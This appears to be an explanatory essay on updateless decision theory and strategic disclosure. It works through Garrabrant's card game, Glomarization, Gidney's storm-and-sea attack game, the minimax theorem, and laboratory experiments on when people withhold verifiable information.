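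The card game fits this description unusually well because B was a player from the start, but that doesn't support the policy view. Game theory offers both the equilibrium in which A shows Low and the commitment solution in which she never shows her card, and the disagreement is over which applies to someone who would have committed but didn't. The ransomware story also makes the policy look more attractive than the card game does, because the company almost never faces the bad case, whereas A draws Low half the time. Her intuitions in favour of paying for a policy may be weaker simply because she has to pay so often.

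Some people think the dispute is largely verbal. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in LessWrong-style decision theories comes from a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is for. A commenter on the ransomware essay similarly said that causal decision theory identifies the rational decision and functional decision theory identifies the rational policy, so a rational policy can include irrational decisions.

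The distinction between a rational policy and a rational act may explain why the two camps talk past each other, but it doesn't tell A what to do. Even if she agrees that hiding is the rational policy and showing is the rational act, she still has to decide whether to show her card. The remaining disagreement is about whether she should give any weight to the $1 she would have lost in a deal that didn't happen. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's problem argued that an agent could consistently care nothing for versions of herself that she knows don't exist. His opponent thought there were reasons to care about them, but admitted that no argument could derive those reasons from the assumption that she doesn't care. That looks right, so the card game is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who is already certain of her position.

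### What the earlier self has to know

A player who wants to follow her earlier plan still has to decide how much her earlier self knew. Suppose A glimpsed a corner of the card before looking at it fully, and thought it 80% likely to be Low. B doesn't know about the glimpse and would still say ½ if he expected her to hide. Given what A knew after the glimpse, always hiding costs 25¢, while showing only Low cards costs $1 with a probability of 20%, or 20¢ on average. If she planned from that point, she would choose to show a Low card. A fully updateless agent would plan from before the glimpse and choose to hide.

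Deciding how far back A should go is harder when the uncertainty is mathematical. Suppose the dealer gives her Low if the 10,000th digit of pi is even and High if it is odd, and neither player can work out the digit in advance. If the digit is even, an earlier self with unlimited computing power would have known that the card would be Low and planned to show it. To justify hiding the card, A has to reason as an earlier self who was still unsure of the digit. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow for such a self, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless decision theory with uncertainty about logic as an open problem in the field.

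Their broader worry about foresight arises because a real agent is smaller than the world she lives in and can't consider all of its possible states. Her *prior*, the probabilities she assigns before any observation, therefore leaves out some situations. Sooner or later she thinks of a possibility that her earlier self never considered, and she then has no earlier plan to follow.

Liam Donovan asked in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's 2018 post why an agent should have to think through every possibility in advance, when she could make a general commitment to follow updateless decision theory and work out what it recommends once she faces a problem.

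Demski agreed that she could, but asked what she would then compute. To find out which policy would have looked best, she needs a particular prior. A Bayesian prior has to list the possibilities explicitly, and putting off the calculation doesn't give her that list. Donovan's proposal is good enough for a player who learns the rules only after seeing a Low card, since she can then reconstruct the two possible deals and their odds. It helps much less in a situation she had never imagined, because any probability she assigns to it now will depend on what she has just seen.

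## Refusing to answer, bluffing and disclosure outside the card game

Garrabrant ends his post by asking readers to remember the card game the next time they assume that only someone with an important secret would *Glomarize*. To Glomarize is to neither confirm nor deny something, whether or not there is anything to hide. The word comes from the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later requested records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that any existed. If it gave this reply only when it had such records, the reply would reveal that they existed, so it has to give the same reply when it has none.

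### Refusing innocent questions

The LessWrong post *Consistent Glomarization should be feasible* gives the example of a witness who refuses to say whether she slept with a man in New York, refuses again about Chicago, and then says "No" about Miami. Her honest answer about Miami does the same damage as showing a Low card, because everyone in court can now guess that the answer for the other two cities is "Yes".

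The card game's loss rule gives a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose a person has a secret with probability q and loses p² dollars when a questioner thinks she has one with probability p. If he knows that she always refuses to answer, he learns nothing from a refusal and she loses q² dollars. If he knows that she answers whenever she is innocent, she loses nothing when innocent and $1 when she has a secret, for an average of q dollars. With a 1% chance of a secret, always refusing costs 0.01¢ and answering when innocent costs an average of 1¢. Refusing therefore cuts her expected loss by a factor of a hundred, while hiding Low cards in the card game only halves A's. An innocent person who refuses loses only a hundredth of a cent.

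These figures assume that the questioner knows her policy, which is a lot to ask of a stranger. Suppose he knows it with probability a, and otherwise takes any refusal to mean a secret with some fixed probability h. Always refusing then has the lower expected loss if

a > h²/(h² + q).

If a questioner who doesn't know her policy would treat every refusal as a confession (h = 1), refusing helps her only if the probability that he knows it is at least 99%. Even if he would consider a refusal only 10% likely to conceal something, the threshold is 50%. In the card game, where q is ½, the threshold for h = 1 was only two-thirds. So when secrets are rare, she gains more by refusing if the questioner understands her policy, but she has to be much surer that he does. A government agency can announce its policy and repeat it for decades, but someone asked about last night usually can't.

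The post responds to a claim that consistent Glomarizing fails even in principle, because too many counterfactual selves might have something to conceal. A person who took them all into account would refuse to discuss almost anything, and the post concedes that this would make her a terrible friend. It suggests that she could use a milder formula for every answer. For example, if someone asked whether she got to bed early, she would reply that either she did or she would rather not say. She would still share most of the harmless facts about her life.

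One commenter preferred a mixed strategy, saying that she only needs to refuse often enough to make a refusal weak evidence. Calculation strongly supports this strategy when the secret has a prior probability of 1% and the questioner knows her policy.

| Innocent questions she refuses | Questioner's belief after a refusal | Expected loss in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1¢ |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 0.5¢ |
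| 1 in 10 | 9% | 0.09¢ |
| All | 1% | 0.01¢ |

Refusing one innocent question in ten gives her over nine-tenths of the benefit of refusing them all. But in the card game, a player who hides one Low card in ten gets less than a fifth of the benefit of hiding them all, because High cards are so common that hiding a few Low ones barely lowers the chance that a hidden card is High.

Several commenters thought that the social awkwardness would outweigh any benefit. Refusing to tell a friend whether you slept well invites further questions and perhaps gossip. If the awkwardness of each refusal is as bad as losing c, refusing every innocent question is worthwhile only when c is below 1¢ for each dollar at stake, and refusing one in ten is worthwhile up to about 9¢. In most small talk, the awkwardness probably exceeds both limits.

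Other commenters would lie or change the subject. In the game, A can't fake a Low card, but a person who can lie convincingly has little reason to refuse innocent questions. One man described a wedding where a friend asked his wife, who was early in a pregnancy, whether she was pregnant. She smiled, said "yep" and took a sip of beer. The friend concluded that she probably wasn't pregnant and didn't feel betrayed later. This did more than Glomarizing could, since it left the friend less suspicious than before.

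Another commenter argued that people mostly want deniability. Somebody who asks a pointed question already suspects the answer, but he can't act without something close to proof. Suppose, then, that she loses $1 if the questioner's belief reaches 50% and nothing otherwise. If he expects everyone to refuse, a refusal leaves him at 1%, and an innocent person loses nothing by refusing. She needs neither a commitment nor updateless reasoning, because refusing is already one of her best options. (If he was at 60% before he asked, refusing costs her the dollar and she should answer.)

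*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022), a study of sellers who hold hard evidence about their products, describes a similar effect. Unravelling can be incomplete when a buyer has only a few responses, such as buying or not buying. In equilibrium, the seller can never earn more than he could by committing himself in advance, but under some conditions he earns just as much. Many everyday refusals to answer may be of this kind. They resemble hiding the Low card in Garrabrant's game, except that the person who refuses gives up nothing.

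### A doomed attack by sea

Four years before the card game, Craig Gidney also looked for a version of these puzzles without a predictor. In June 2014 he linked on LessWrong to his blog post *Counterintuitive Counterfactual Strategies* (2014). He had been thinking about a form of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and wondered whether someone could have reason to sacrifice herself for a counterfactual self when nobody had predicted her choice.

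In his game, a coin toss decides whether the sea will be calm or stormy. The attacker learns the result and approaches a city by land or by sea. The defender sees the route but not the weather, and either fights or runs. If the defender runs, the attacker gains 20 points for the city. If the defender fights, the city walls hold off a land attack and neither side loses points. A fleet that arrives over calm water wins 10 points for the battle and 20 for the city, while one that arrives through a storm loses 10. The attacker loses another 10 points for sailing through a storm, whether the defender fights or runs.

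| Weather | Route | Defender runs | Defender fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Land | 20 | 0 |
| Calm | Sea | 20 | 30 |
| Stormy | Land | 20 | 0 |
| Stormy | Sea | 10 | −20 |

The table gives the attacker's points, which the defender wants to keep as low as possible. It omits the 11 points the attacker always loses for learning the weather.

The defender should always fight a land attack, which holds the attacker to 0 instead of 20. Knowing this, the attacker should always sail when the sea is calm. It remains to decide how often to sail in a storm. If she does so with probability x, then before the coin toss she can expect

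15 − 10x if the defender fights every fleet, and

10 + 5x if he runs from every fleet.

A defender who knows x will choose whichever is lower. The attacker therefore does best at x = ⅓, where the two are equal. This gives her 11⅔ points, or ⅔ of a point after the charge. If she never sailed in storms, the defender would run from every fleet and she would lose one point after the charge.

Gidney emphasizes how strange this looks to an attacker who has just seen storm clouds. She would lose nothing by attacking by land, but one time in three she must order her sailors into a battle they will lose. Gidney writes that the defender "is not going to run", and that the doomed attack is worthwhile only because it makes fleets sent in calm weather look weak.

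This exaggerates the sacrifice. When the attacker sails in a third of storms, the defender does equally well by fighting or running, and the post admits that it chose a defender who always fights arbitrarily. That defender isn't playing an equilibrium strategy, because the attacker could stop sailing in storms and raise her average from 11⅔ to 15. To remove that temptation, he has to run from fleets with a probability b that makes sailing in a storm exactly as good as marching:

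10b − 20(1 − b) = 0, so b = ⅔.

A fleet that sails in a storm then gains 10 points two-thirds of the time and loses 20 the rest of the time, for an average of 0. Marching by land also gives 0, so an attacker who looks only at the storm in front of her has no reason to avoid the sea, but no particular reason to choose it a third of the time either. A player with a Low card is worse off, since hiding it costs her 25¢ more than showing it.

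One reader on LessWrong compared the game to poker, where if a player bets heavily only on strong hands, everyone folds when she does. Gidney answered that he had wanted the benefit of hiding information to be counterfactual, unlike in poker. At equilibrium, though, his attacker bluffs much as a poker player does. Her stormy fleet usually scares the defender away and takes the city, so the bluff often benefits her in the same round.

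### Why commitment matters only in the card game

The attacker in Gidney's game doesn't need to precommit, because the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee herself equals the lowest average to which the other can hold her, if both can randomise. Gidney nevertheless concludes that the ability to precommit is an important part of playing such games well.

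The attacker can guarantee herself 11⅔ by sailing in a third of storms, even if the defender knows her plan. The defender can hold her to that amount by running from two-thirds of fleets. The most she could get by publicly committing to a plan is therefore 11⅔, the same as she gets by playing the equilibrium.

Commitment does help A in the card game. The theorem doesn't apply there because the game is not zero-sum. A zero-sum game needs the players' losses to have the same total for every combination of moves, including moves the other player didn't expect. In the card game, the average losses have the same total under every policy A might choose only if B has correctly worked out that policy.

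Suppose B expects A to hide her card and says ½ when he sees nothing. If she hides a Low card, each player loses 25¢. If she shows it, neither loses anything. Showing the Low card helps both players, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

A small change to the rules confirms that this shared interest creates the problem. If A collects whatever B loses, instead of losing p² herself, she wants him to be wrong. Suppose he says ½ when he sees no card. Whether her card is High or Low, she gains 25¢ by hiding it and nothing by showing it, so she has a selfish reason to hide it in the present deal. Never showing is then an equilibrium, and she has nothing to gain by promising it in advance.

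Bluffing in poker is poor evidence that people already reason updatelessly, because in a two-player game an ordinary calculation of expected winnings, given the card a player holds, supports the right bluffs. A situation has the structure of Garrabrant's game only if someone wants to share good news with a person who wants to hear it, but would do better on average by never sharing any. Sellers, job applicants and friends often want to share good news. Whether they would do better on average by never sharing it depends on how their losses grow with the other person's suspicion.

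### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders could show or hide a fact but couldn't lie about it. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) repeated one version of the experiment with 60 students at the University of Maryland. A sender drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and either showed it or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Each student kept the same role for 50 rounds, played with a random, anonymous partner in each, and learned the results only at the end. The main change from the earlier experiment was that receivers could no longer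 guess half-numbers such as 2.5.

| Number | How often senders showed it | Sender's pay if the receiver guesses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | −29 |
| 2 | 29% | 17 |
| 3 | 73% | 57 |
| 4 | 92% | 90 |
| 5 | 95% | 110 |

The pay is in experimental units worth half a cent each. Under full unravelling, senders would show every number above 1 and receivers would treat silence as a 1. Receivers who saw no number actually guessed 2.25 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged about 1.79, so receivers were somewhat too trusting.

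A 5 in this experiment corresponds to A's Low card, since it is the number a sender would most like to show. As with Garrabrant's squared loss, a sender does better on average if she commits before the draw to hiding every number. If the receiver knew that she never showed her number, his best guess would be 3 and she would earn 57 units every time. If she always showed it and he guessed correctly, she would average 49. When she drew a 5, however, hiding it would earn her 53 units less than showing it.

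The students did nearly the reverse. They showed almost every 5, and only 39 of their 642 silences concealed a 4 or a 5. They mostly kept quiet because they had bad numbers, as anyone would with a High card. Silences like Garrabrant's were so rare that they could have been mistakes.

This doesn't show that the students would reject updateless reasoning if they understood it. Receivers got a new anonymous partner every round, so they couldn't predict what a particular sender would do with a 5. An updateless sender would also have shown her 5, because her policy had almost no effect on the guesses. An experiment that tests Garrabrant's question would need receivers who can predict individual senders.

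There is much better evidence that senders were responding to trusting receivers. Jin and colleagues asked senders what they thought receivers would guess, and found that these beliefs were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. In the Maryland replication, about 82% of senders' choices were the best ones given their stated beliefs. Farina and Leccese report that disclosure in the 2021 experiment became almost complete when players received feedback and switched roles. If senders had been hiding good numbers as a matter of policy, learning how receivers reacted to silence would have given them less reason to stop.

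A second group of 60 students played a version in which each sender had two numbers and could show or hide each one. Senders expected a receiver who saw one number to be more suspicious about the other, and they showed 33% of their 1s and 2s, up from 17% with a single number. But receivers became more trusting. Their average guess for a hidden number rose to 2.58, although the hidden numbers averaged only about 1.87. So senders' expectations about what receivers will think can change how senders behave, even when those expectations are wrong.

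Naive receivers don't fully explain why people withhold information, however. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which a computer played the receiver, so the receiver couldn't be naive. Some people still withheld information that they should have disclosed according to the theory.

In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was more favourable, receivers guessed higher after silence and senders disclosed less. In some cases, receivers ended up knowing less than they would have without the signal. Similarly, a person with a good reputation may keep quiet because others will think well of her anyway, even if she has no concern for her counterfactual selves.

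The closest laboratory work to Garrabrant's question is *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), which gave senders some power to commit. It compared verifiable messages, which receivers could trust, with messages that might be false. In theory, commitment should lead senders to reveal less when their information is verifiable, as in the card game, and more when it isn't. The subjects' behaviour moved in the predicted directions, so people seem to grasp some of the value of planning before they know what they will have to hide. But some senders showed what the paper calls "commitment blindness" and revealed too much verifiable information. Players like these might show a Low card even if they could commit in advance not to.
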